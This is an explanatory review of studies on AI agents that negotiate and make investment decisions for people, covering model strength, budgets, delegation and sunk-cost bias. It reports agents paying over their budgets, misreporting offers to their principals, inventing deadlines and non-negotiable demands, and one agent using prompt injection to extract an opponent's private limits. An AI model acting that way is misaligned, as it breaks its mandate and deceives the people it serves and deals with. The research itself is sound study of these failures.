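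Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to rule out that many did notice. A significant result would have required at least 20 of the 28 to prefer the Opus run. Even if 70% of all people had that preference, a sample of this size would reach 20 only about half the time.

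Still, these participants were unusually well informed, because they saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, while an ordinary customer sees only one.

The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that makes the models, and they traded with colleagues. Anthropic notes that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial. Strangers and firms might exploit a weak agent more aggressively.

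A strong agent can also bargain well for the wrong thing. In Run A, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents knew the people they represented when employees in six offices exchanged books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Missing information about the participants hurt the results more than poor trading did.

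Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its result six times as much as telling it to be ruthless, which added only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026).

### Price gaps between nine models

Project Deal compared two models from one developer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the newest from early 2025. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties.

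Both agents had the retail price. Only the seller had the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer had its budget. Zhu, Sun and colleagues repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The prompts instructed buyers to get the lowest possible price, and instructed both agents to reject any deal that broke their limit. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

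OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 negotiated the worst. But o3 closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

The researchers estimated the cost of using a weak agent by replacing one agent in a baseline pair of DeepSeek-R1 agents. They used the 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

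| Weaker model | As buyer, price paid | As seller, price received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 2% more | 8% less |
| Qwen2.5 14B | about 1% more | 7% less |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, partly because the baseline price was already close to retail. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled about 6% below the retail price on average, so a weak buyer could pay only about 6.5% more than that before reaching the full retail price, whereas a weak seller could be pushed down to its cost.

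The figures that Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe as sellers' lost profit are drops in price, and profit falls by a larger percentage. Suppose an item costs the seller $800 and sells for $1,000 when the agents are equally strong. If the price drops 14% to $860, the profit falls from $200 to $60, or by 70%.

### Broken budgets and hard caps

When the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, no price could satisfy both sides. The agents should have walked away, but some models agreed to a deal anyway. The supply contract and rice haggling tasks did not test this situation. The table shows how often, in percent, each model broke its own limit across all five budgets.

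| Model | Paid more than its budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

These averages understate the problem for people with little money, because every violation came from the three budgets below the retail price. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone with a list price of about $1,000. The agent bought it for $900.

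As buyers, o3 and o4-mini got some of the best prices but exceeded their budgets more often than DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini, so choosing a better bargainer is a poor way to prevent overspending.

A hard cap works better. An ordinary program compares the price with the principal's limit and blocks the payment if the price is too high. This would have stopped the $900 purchase whichever model had agreed to it. A seller can use the same kind of check to block sales below its cost. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's 2026 experiment signed no loss-making contracts, so newer models may need this protection less often, but the check takes very little computing.

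A budget cap doesn't stop an agent from overpaying below the limit, and knowing the cap can make the agent bargain worse. With budgets 20% above the retail price, some buyers paid more than retail, although the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did. The overpayment often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then aimed for that figure. If a phone retails for $1,000 and the budget is $1,200, a cap at the budget would allow a price of $1,100, but a second rule against paying more than retail would block it.

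Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. They suggest that agents stop bargaining once an offer fits the budget. But part of the gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to make a permitted deal. A principal could enforce the budget through the payment software and give the agent only a lower target price, but the experiment did not test this.

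Some weak agents had the opposite problem and negotiated for too long. Qwen2.5 7B in particular often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. A limit on rounds is an easy way to end such a negotiation, but the buyer still leaves without the product.

### The argument that unequal agents widen inequality

A better agent gets a better price, mostly at the other side's expense. If better agents cost more, wealthy people and large firms will have them more often. Zhu, Sun and colleagues imagine consumers with small models on their phones facing merchants with large models in the cloud. People with weaker agents may not notice that they are losing money, in which case they have no reason to switch agents. Small losses add up over many purchases. A household that buys $20,000 worth of goods a year through an agent that pays 2% too much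 loses $400.

The argument is weakest in linking wealth to the quality of the agent. Haggling over a car need not take much more computing than haggling over a lamp, and a 2% better price on a $20,000 car saves $400. That could justify paying for a stronger model for that one purchase, even on a small income. The greater obstacle for large purchases may be that people don't know the model matters, and Project Deal's survey suggests that they won't learn this from experience. On small purchases, the better model could cost more than it saves.

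In the nine-model experiment, weak sellers facing strong buyers did worst. Stanford HAI applies this finding to small suppliers whose large corporate customers automate their purchasing. A small supplier that loses 14% on a contract is worse off than a shopper who pays 2% too much for a phone.

One possible remedy is for a government, a bank or the marketplace to give everybody a free agent of decent quality. This agent may not need to be the best available, because in Project Deal prices were almost the same between two Haiku agents as between two Opus agents. But the remedy fails if the other side brings a better agent, as a large merchant probably would. A marketplace that supplies the agent and earns a commission on every sale also has a conflict of interest.

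A marketplace could instead match agents of similar ability. Where this worked, it would remove the gap, but it would also prevent many good trades. If half of the participants have a strong agent and half a weak one, about half of all possible pairs are unequal. A person who wants a particular folding bicycle also can't choose a different seller for it. Ability also depends on the role. The Qwen3-Max agents did well as buyers and badly as sellers, so a single rating per model would produce some bad matches.

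Another reply is that people without agents rarely bargain as equals with a large company; they pay the listed price or go elsewhere. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and make it easier to leave a service. Agents acting for many users could also identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints.

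The nine-model experiment offers modest support. In the 39 comparable deals, a GPT-3.5 buyer facing a DeepSeek-R1 seller got 3.0% off the retail price, while a DeepSeek-R1 buyer got 6.1%. Even the buyer with the weaker agent did better than someone who paid the listed price, so inequality between buyers can grow while all of them gain. That gain would shrink if merchants raised their listed prices because they expected every buyer's agent to haggle.

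The outcome also depends on whether platforms give agents access. Many now ban automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over such access. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorized agent, that agents and platforms should be open about their actions, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. Their argument concerns what good agents could do for people, but under the same rules a person with a weak agent would gain access to the market and still get worse deals.

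### What an agent owes the other side

If stronger agents can exploit weaker ones, developers have to decide how hard their agents should bargain. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this, according to Colliander. Two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking told the newspaper that the company wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Possible uses included haggling over goods, customer-service disputes and salary negotiations. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources.

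One idea was a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and rules. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese article on the same report, adds that Anthropic was working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The company was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents.

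Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran the competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, found one agent that tried to extract private information from its opponent by prompt injection. This means planting instructions in a message that the other agent might obey. A hard cap would not stop an agent from revealing its reservation price in this way.

Vaccaro thinks capable models could either reduce or increase inequality. They could provide skilled negotiation to people who have never had the time to learn it or the money to hire someone, but they could also entrench existing advantages if the people with the most resources get the strongest models.

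The rules for human representatives are a partial model for agents. In Colliander's account of Project Swap, Anthropic's researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood the client. This could set a minimum standard for how well an agent serves its own client, but it would not determine how considerate the agent should be to the other side.

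That consideration can leave the agent's own principal worse off. In the book exchange, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals wanted less so that everyone would get one. With the $80 bicycle and a seller who would take $50, a strong buyer's agent might get the price down to $52. If it settled for an even split at $65 instead, its principal would pay $13 more in order to be fair to a stranger. A signed mandate would at least let the buyer decide beforehand whether to do that.

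## Instructions, supervision and the choice to delegate

Two people who use the same model can get very different deals because they write different instructions and step in at different moments, and one may ignore the agent altogether. Several experiments have therefore held the model fixed and varied how people use it.

### Warm and dominant agents

MIT ran the largest of these experiments in February 2025, the competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. Altogether, 278 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small model of 2024. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, describes a tournament with three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The organisers scored each agent on four measures:

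- Value claimed is what the agent gained compared with having no deal. A buyer who could get a similar chair elsewhere for $80 and pays $60 claims $20.
- Value created is the two sides' combined points in negotiations over several issues.
- The counterpart's satisfaction comes from a questionnaire about the outcome, the process, fairness and the relationship, which the opposing agent answered.
- Efficiency is the number of messages, where fewer is better.

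To see how agents can create value, suppose a tenant cares mostly about the moving date and a landlord mostly about the length of the lease. Each gets 1,000 points for winning the issue it cares about more and 200 for winning the other. If they split both issues down the middle, each gets 600 points, for a total of 1,200. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to it, each gets 1,000, for a total of 2,000.

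Warm agents, meaning those that were friendly and sympathetic towards the other side, did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents, which pushed hard for their own terms, claimed more value, but they also had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two negotiating agents. The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" included instructions to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Its opponents often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best terms, and it did well at both claiming and creating value.

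The loss from failed deals can outweigh the gain from better prices. For the buyer who could get a similar chair elsewhere for $80, a ruthless agent that gets a deal 60% of the time, at $55, gains 0.6 × $25 = $15 on average. A friendlier agent that gets a deal 90% of the time, at $60, gains 0.9 × $20 = $18. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the other side's alternatives are so poor that it can't walk away.

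The participants chose their own style, so these results are correlations. People who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were also better in other ways. The ranking also rewarded the counterpart's satisfaction, which matters little to a principal who will never meet the seller again. The opponents that walked away all ran on one small model, so agents on newer models might walk away more or less readily.

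The competition's overall winner, NegoMate, was instructed to prepare before each negotiation by analysing its goals, weighing the issues and deciding when to walk away. Reasoning models do some of this without being told, so such a prompt may help them less. Some agents were tricked into revealing their private limits.

### More varied results from one model

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) tested whether people's results become more alike when everyone delegates to the same model. The task was the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal divided a surplus of $4,000. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's agent, and the agents bargained with other participants' agents. Other people bargained over the same car in person, in real time.

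In *Agentic Interactions*, the agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained directly. Some variation would occur even with identical prompts, because language models produce different text each time, but the differences between prompt writers persisted across opponents. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and a numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. The second figure may be too high, because a representation with many numbers can match some of the variation by chance.

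The differences persisted even though participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their prompts. Using better models also changed little. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and describe it as a possible new source of inequality in their full abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025). Someone who bargains badly in person may write good prompts, and vice versa.

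Some of the variation may reflect attitudes to risk rather than skill. Imas and colleagues argue that these attitudes should not matter, because every participant had the same goal of earning the largest surplus. But participants received a bonus of about $1 for every $1,000 of surplus and no bonus if the deal failed, so a cautious participant could sensibly have told the agent to settle early.

The results also seem to conflict with Anthropic's book exchange, in which telling an agent to be ruthless made little difference to its results. One explanation is that Anthropic's comparison changed only the agent's style, whereas participants in the car experiment wrote whole strategies, which could include opening offers and rules for conceding.

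### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

A principal can also stay involved while the agent works. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues. The 243 participants played three games in groups of three, with a different kind of help in each game. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and all three kinds ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

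| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals made with its help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Participants who would choose it for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Change in the group's total gain | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21.4% of participants wanted no help. People who preferred the adviser often mentioned control, while those who preferred the delegate liked having less to do. The last row shows the difference, in percentage points of the largest possible gain, from 72 groups that played without AI in the earlier study and achieved 53.7% of that gain.

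The delegate's advantage is less certain than the summary of *Choose Your Agent* suggests. Its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The comparison groups also played earlier, so something other than the delegate may have changed. The effect is suspiciously large too, because it implies that groups with a delegate reached about 62% of the possible gain while using it for only half of their proposals. In simulations where agents made every move, groups reached only 59.5%.

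### Adjusting for people who did not delegate

About 35% of participants with access to the delegate never let it make a proposal. The average effect of access therefore mixes people who used it with people who didn't. Access raised an individual's gain by 2.8 points on average. If it did nothing for non-users, the 64.6% who used the delegate must have gained

2.8 / 0.646 = 4.3 points.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues report this adjusted figure with a p-value of 0.061 before correction and 0.18 after. The individual effect of 2.8 points is the group's 8.4 divided by three, so it is not separate evidence for the group result.

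The adjustment also depends on an assumption that fails in this game, because each player's trades affect the others. Players without AI achieved 17.9% of the possible gain. In delegate games, users achieved 20.1% and non-users 21.8%, which are 2.2 and 3.9 points higher. Good bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves, which would raise the non-users' figure, but these results do not show that a person gains 4.3 points by delegating.

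### Whether people filtered out good advice

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious, whereas the delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged. In adviser games, accepted trades that began with the AI's help created an average joint gain of $3.20, compared with $2.68 for trades that players proposed alone. Yet players made 45% of their proposals without the adviser, and when they used it they changed 29% of its offers. Only 30.5% changed a proposal after hearing from the coach. When the coach commented on their decision to accept or reject an offer, they stuck with that decision 96% of the time.

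But the filter can explain only a small part of the difference between adviser and delegate games:

| Accepted trades | Adviser games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed with AI help | 158 trades, $3.20 each | 160 trades, $3.29 each |
| Proposed by the player alone | 157 trades, $2.68 each | 186 trades, $3.11 each |

Trades made with AI help produced about $21 more in total in the delegate games, while trades that players proposed alone produced about $158 more. Almost 90% of the difference therefore comes from proposals the delegate did not make. Players may have copied its bolder offers, or its trades may have left them with better opportunities. However, the adviser contributed about as many good trades to its games without any such benefit. Zhu, Thain and colleagues also concede that differences between the people who chose to play alone probably explain part of the result.

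Time pressure also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. The delegate could then act at once, but players with an adviser still had to read the suggestion and decide. A principal with more time to consider an offer might use advice much better.

### Agents with their principal present

A principal's involvement may also change how the agent itself behaves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied this in 11,200 negotiations, using seven games and eight models. In half the negotiations, both agents had a written description of their principals' preferences and worked alone. In the other half, one agent had to learn its principal's preferences through conversation, could consult the principal again later, and needed the principal's approval for the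 final deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the principal. Both agents in a negotiation ran on the same model.

The table shows how much more an agent earned with its principal present, and how often it misled its principal or the other side. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the misleading or otherwise improper behaviour, which included false reports, invented deadlines and promises outside the deal's scope.

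| Model | Change in payout | Towards principal | Towards other side, principal absent | Towards other side, principal present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
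| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Average | +13.7% | 14.3% | 2.6% | 5.5% |

Agents bargained harder when a principal was present. They made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 without a principal, and in most games they conceded less each time. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% without a principal. One principal described a figure as a strong target and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

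Harder bargaining raised payouts mainly where one side's gain is the other's loss. They rose by 36% in a game about a single price and by 26% in the division of $100, but barely changed in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where the agents had to find trades that suited both sides. The chip game also depends on such trades, which may help explain why the adviser and the coach had so little effect there. Only one side had a principal present, so much of the gain came at the other side's expense and might disappear if both principals took part.

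Adding the principal also meant that the agent got its information through a conversation and that a second model contributed to the bargaining. A weaker agent could have earned more simply because GPT-5.6 Terra gave it good advice.

Pan and colleagues tested part of this with a passive principal, who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The payout gain disappeared (−0.3%), but agents still misled their principals in 8.6% of negotiations and treated the other side improperly in 3.7%. A principal who gave guidance at the start and then became passive got about half the gain (7.0%), and agents misbehaved at nearly the same rates as they did with the fully passive principal.

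The most common fault towards principals was misreporting, which occurred in 13% of negotiations. An agent might tell its principal that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. An agent working alone has nobody to report to, so it cannot misreport. The 14.3% in the table therefore does not mean that the principal's presence made honest agents dishonest. Improper behaviour towards the other side, which is a fairer comparison, roughly doubled, and longer negotiations explained about a third of that increase. None of this behaviour was associated with higher payouts, so a principal who looked only at the final price would not notice it.

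### The price of control

*The Coasean Singularity?* describes the choice to use an agent as a trade-off between the quality of the agent's decisions and the effort it saves. The preference for the adviser suggests that many people also value control. Keeping control cost little in the chip game, where accepted trades earned each participant roughly $0.70 less in an adviser game than in a delegate game. Participants also did not know beforehand how good the AI was, so declining to hand over every decision to it was hardly irrational.

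The chip game could not measure the value of control when an agent makes a serious mistake, because a bad trade there costs only a few dollars. Suppose an agent saves its principal $5 on each of 99 purchases, compared with what she would have paid by bargaining herself, and then spends $600 on a laptop she can't use. She is $105 worse off overall. If the agent had needed her approval for purchases over $100, she could have stopped the laptop purchase and kept most of the savings.

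Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose a similar compromise, in which the agent announces a decision and carries it out unless the principal objects within a set time. They have not tested it, and they warn that a principal who feels obliged to check everything will lose the benefit of delegating. She may also keep making good offers worse.

Approval protects the principal only if she knows what she is approving. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, principals had to approve the final deal but could not see the messages between the agents, so they depended on their own agent's account. A payment service could avoid this by showing the principal the price and terms directly from the seller's formal offer before she decides.

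## Sunk costs and the continuation of failing projects

A principal who has approved one payment for a project may later have to decide whether to approve another. Suppose an agent manages the development of a new product for a firm. Finishing the product will cost another $1 million, and it will then bring in $0.8 million. If the firm has already spent S million dollars, its total profit in millions is

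0.8 − 1 − S if it finishes, and

−S if it stops.

Finishing is worse by $0.2 million whatever S is. The firm should therefore stop, whether it has spent $1 million or $9 million.

The same rule can favour continuing. If the product will bring in $1.2 million, the firm should finish it, even if it has spent $9 million and will lose $8.8 million overall. An agent that cancelled the project because it had gone badly would cost the firm another $0.2 million.

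In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer state the rule that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions." They also quote a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to start building plants before opponents noticed. The executive reasoned that nobody in their right mind would stop the work once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground.

Firms do seem to break the rule. When a company buys another with a fixed number of its own shares, movements of the whole stock market between the signing and the completion of the deal change the price it pays. Guenzel, in *In Too Deep*, used these accidental changes to show that buyers who had paid more were less likely to sell the acquired business later. A rise in cost from the lower to the upper quartile reduced the rate of such sales by 8% to 9%. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*,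 found no standard sunk-cost bias when people decided whether to continue a project after an initial investment.

### Good reasons to persist

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that taking past spending into account is often rational, because that spending can carry information, affect a reputation, or limit the money and time that remain.

The argument about information applies to anyone with a poor memory. *Mnemonomics* models an investor who pays for a project in two stages and may forget the original forecast in between. Suppose the investor starts a project only if its expected revenue exceeds its total cost. If the first stage cost $9 million and the second costs $1 million, the investor must have expected revenue of more than $10 million. With a first stage of $1 million, that threshold would have been only $2 million. An investor who has forgotten the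 forecast can therefore use the first-stage bill to infer the least it could have been. An agent that starts a new session with access only to the firm's accounts is in the same position. Once it has a reliable new forecast of $0.8 million, though, the old bill provides no further information.

A limited budget can also justify finishing a failing project. A firm that has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget can afford the last $1 million needed to finish its current project, but not a better project that costs $3 million. If the current project will bring in more than $1 million, finishing it may be the best option.

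Reputation can also be a reason to finish a project. If cancelling the product would cost the firm $0.3 million in lost business from disappointed customers, finishing it at a loss of $0.2 million is cheaper. None of these cases breaks the rule, because each reason concerns a future gain or cost. An agent can only consider such a reason if it knows about it, so a principal who cares about reputation has to say so in the instructions.

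The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that the sunk cost bias may help individuals by encouraging them to learn. It argues that the convincing examples of it come mostly from organizations, where the cause is probably something other than psychology, such as competition.

### Staw's investment task

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw devised an experiment to find out when people invest more in a failing course of action because of what they have already invested, a pattern he called escalation of commitment. Participants played a financial executive at a company with falling profits and gave $10 million for research to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Five years later in the scenario, they learned whether that division had recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two. Other participants made only the second decision,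 after a predecessor had made the first. People gave the most to the previously funded division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

The task has no correct answer because the participant doesn't know how much an extra dollar would earn in either division. A declining division may be a poor investment, or it may need money to recover. The evidence for escalation is therefore the difference between people who made the first choice and people who inherited it.

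In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials of this task and three variations on the April 2025 version of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The table shows how much of the $20 million the model gave to the original division in the standard task, in millions of dollars.

| Who made the first investment | Division had declined | Division had recovered |
|---|---|---|
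| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The model gave a declining division slightly less money when it had chosen that division itself, whereas people tend to give more. It mainly responded to results, whoever had made the first choice. On average, it gave 71% to 77% of the money to the original division if that division had recovered, and to the other division if the original one had declined.

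Something other than responsibility may explain the small gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million. The prompt included a warning that senior management was watching the model's performance and that its job depended on sound judgement, but only when the model had made the first investment itself rather than inherited it. This threat to its job could have made the model quicker to move money out of a failing division.

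In another study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed a plan for the second. When the vice-president wanted to put more into a declining division, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. But it supported moving money out of a declining division in only 12.6% of trials, and out of a recovering one in 85.8%. An adviser that went by the divisions' results would have supported the first move and opposed the second. Barkett and colleagues nevertheless count this study as evidence of rational behaviour. These odd results may come from how they coded the answers, because they label all four rates as support for escalation, including the two for plans to switch.

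### Two agents deciding together

Barkett and colleagues tested whether two agents would catch each other's mistakes in 500 trials. The agents exchanged three rounds of messages before allocating the money, and the original division had declined in every trial. In 249 trials, one agent decided and the other only advised it, while in the other 251 the agents decided jointly as peers.

When the model decided alone, it never gave more than $8 million of the $20 million to a declining division it had chosen. But escalation occurred in 46.2% of the trials with an adviser and in 99.2% of the trials with two peers.

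If the 99.2% figure is right, joint decisions by peers are a serious risk, but it is not entirely clear what the figure measures. Barkett and colleagues do not say how much money the original division had to receive for a trial to count as escalation. They also report that consumer products received an average share of 0.462 with an adviser and 0.992 with peers, the same digits as the two escalation rates. Those shares would give an overall average of 0.728, but the paper reports 0.487. The mistake is probably in the shares, because the number of escalating trials agrees with the reported significance test.

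The experiment also has no comparison condition to show whether past spending caused the result. Every pair of agents had made the first investment, and every investment had gone badly. The two peers might have favoured the same division even if nobody had invested in it before, for instance because one agent proposed it and the other politely agreed. The paper's discussion section also groups this study with the two in which the model behaved rationally, which adds to the uncertainty.

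A firm that uses several agents can check for the problem by having the same agents decide with and without the investment history. Until it has done this, the adviser arrangement looks safer than joint decisions, but a single agent did better than either.

### An executive with a stake in the division

The last of the four studies put the model under much more pressure. In 2,000 trials, it played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one gained momentum. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division. The executive also faced a divorce and a child's college fees, and could lose their job and reputation. The model then divided $50 million between the two divisions.

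On average, the model gave 68.95% of the money, or about $34.5 million, to the declining division. The division got at least 60% in 97.45% of the trials. Barkett and colleagues interpret this as strong escalation of commitment, caused by the model's identification with the division.

But the stock options give the executive a simpler reason to favour it. Suppose that moving $10 million to the stronger division would raise the company's profit by $1 million but reduce the value of the executive's options by $100,000. An executive who needs the money for college fees would leave the $10 million where it is, even with no attachment to past decisions. That choice would hurt the company, but it would result from a conflict of interest rather than a sunk-cost fallacy, so the model may have played the role correctly.

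The prompt also had the model weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs, reputation and a long-term professional identity, which is close to telling it to take past spending into account.

Barkett and colleagues compared the result only with an even split, which a neutral decision-maker would not necessarily choose. A better comparison would keep the divisions' results the same and change one pressure at a time. For example, if the model still favoured the declining division when the options depended on the whole company's performance, self-interest could not explain its choice.

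The large number of trials adds less certainty than it seems to, because at least half of the model's allocations took one of two values. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%.

The right remedy depends on whether the agent continues a failing project because of escalation or self-interest. Reminding it to ignore sunk costs would not help if it is serving the interests of its assigned role. In that case, the firm should give the agent a role whose only stated interest is the firm's own.

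### Recognition of famous experiments

A model may know Staw's task, like other famous experiments, from its training data. It could then copy the human error or give the textbook answer, and neither would show how it handles an unfamiliar project. A model is likely to recognize the task in Barkett and colleagues' prompts, because they use Staw's two divisions and place the decisions in 1967 and 1972.

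In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) measured how much such recognition can matter. Each experiment had a textbook version and a version with invented content, and the prompt either named the experiment or presented the task as routine. Some prompts also gave the model an agreeable or disagreeable personality.

Naming the experiment in the prompt had the largest effect in Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other members of a group all give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of people go along with the group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it conformed in 83.3% of the critical trials when the prompt did, sometimes after writing down the correct answer. With invented symbols instead of lines, naming the experiment still raised conformity from zero to 39.2%. Two Llama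 models stayed close to zero in both cases.

Bose then tested gpt-oss-120B for sunk costs by comparing how often it continued a project with and without a sentence about earlier spending. Each condition had 160 answers. People continue about 35 percentage points more often when they have already spent money. The model showed no difference in nine of twelve conditions, and the largest difference in the other three was 1.9 points. Neither naming the experiment nor assigning the model a personality changed this.

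The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. An agent could pass by following that statement, whereas a manager usually has to work out whether a project is still worth finishing. The experiment therefore shows that a mention of past spending did not override a plain recommendation to stop, but not what the model would do with uncertain forecasts.

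Naming the experiment did not make the model copy the human error. But the model made almost no errors without the name either, so the experiment could not have detected whether recognizing an experiment helps a model avoid a mistake that it would make in a task it did not recognize.

Earlier tests also found weak effects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on management decisions in 200 generated scenarios. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.48 for framing (choosing differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses). GPT-4o is now an old model, and its average score may hide larger effects in some scenarios.

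### Probabilities behind a refusal to invest

A model's choices can stay the same while its preferences shift. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shift in Jev, a TypeSafe model that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev picks an option from a list and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

The researchers used version 1.13.0 in an investment task from Arkes and Blumer and in an edited version of it. They asked each question with and without prior spending and with the answers in both orders. All 2,000 responses refused to invest. The average probability of investing still rose in every comparison:

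| Task | No prior spending | Prior spending, "No" listed first | Prior spending, "Yes" listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00% | 7.12% | 5.92% |
| Edited | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.39% |

The increases range from 4.9 to 9.4 percentage points, with narrow confidence intervals. They were larger on the edited task, so Jev was not simply repeating something it had learned about the original.

These probabilities matter when software acts on them. Suppose a firm's system cancels a project automatically if the probability of stopping is at least 95%, and otherwise asks a manager. In the original task, Jev gave a 99% probability of stopping when there was no prior spending, so the system would cancel the project. With prior spending, the probability fell to about 93% or 94%, so the project would continue until a manager reviewed it. The firm would treat two projects with the same prospects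 differently because one had already cost more.

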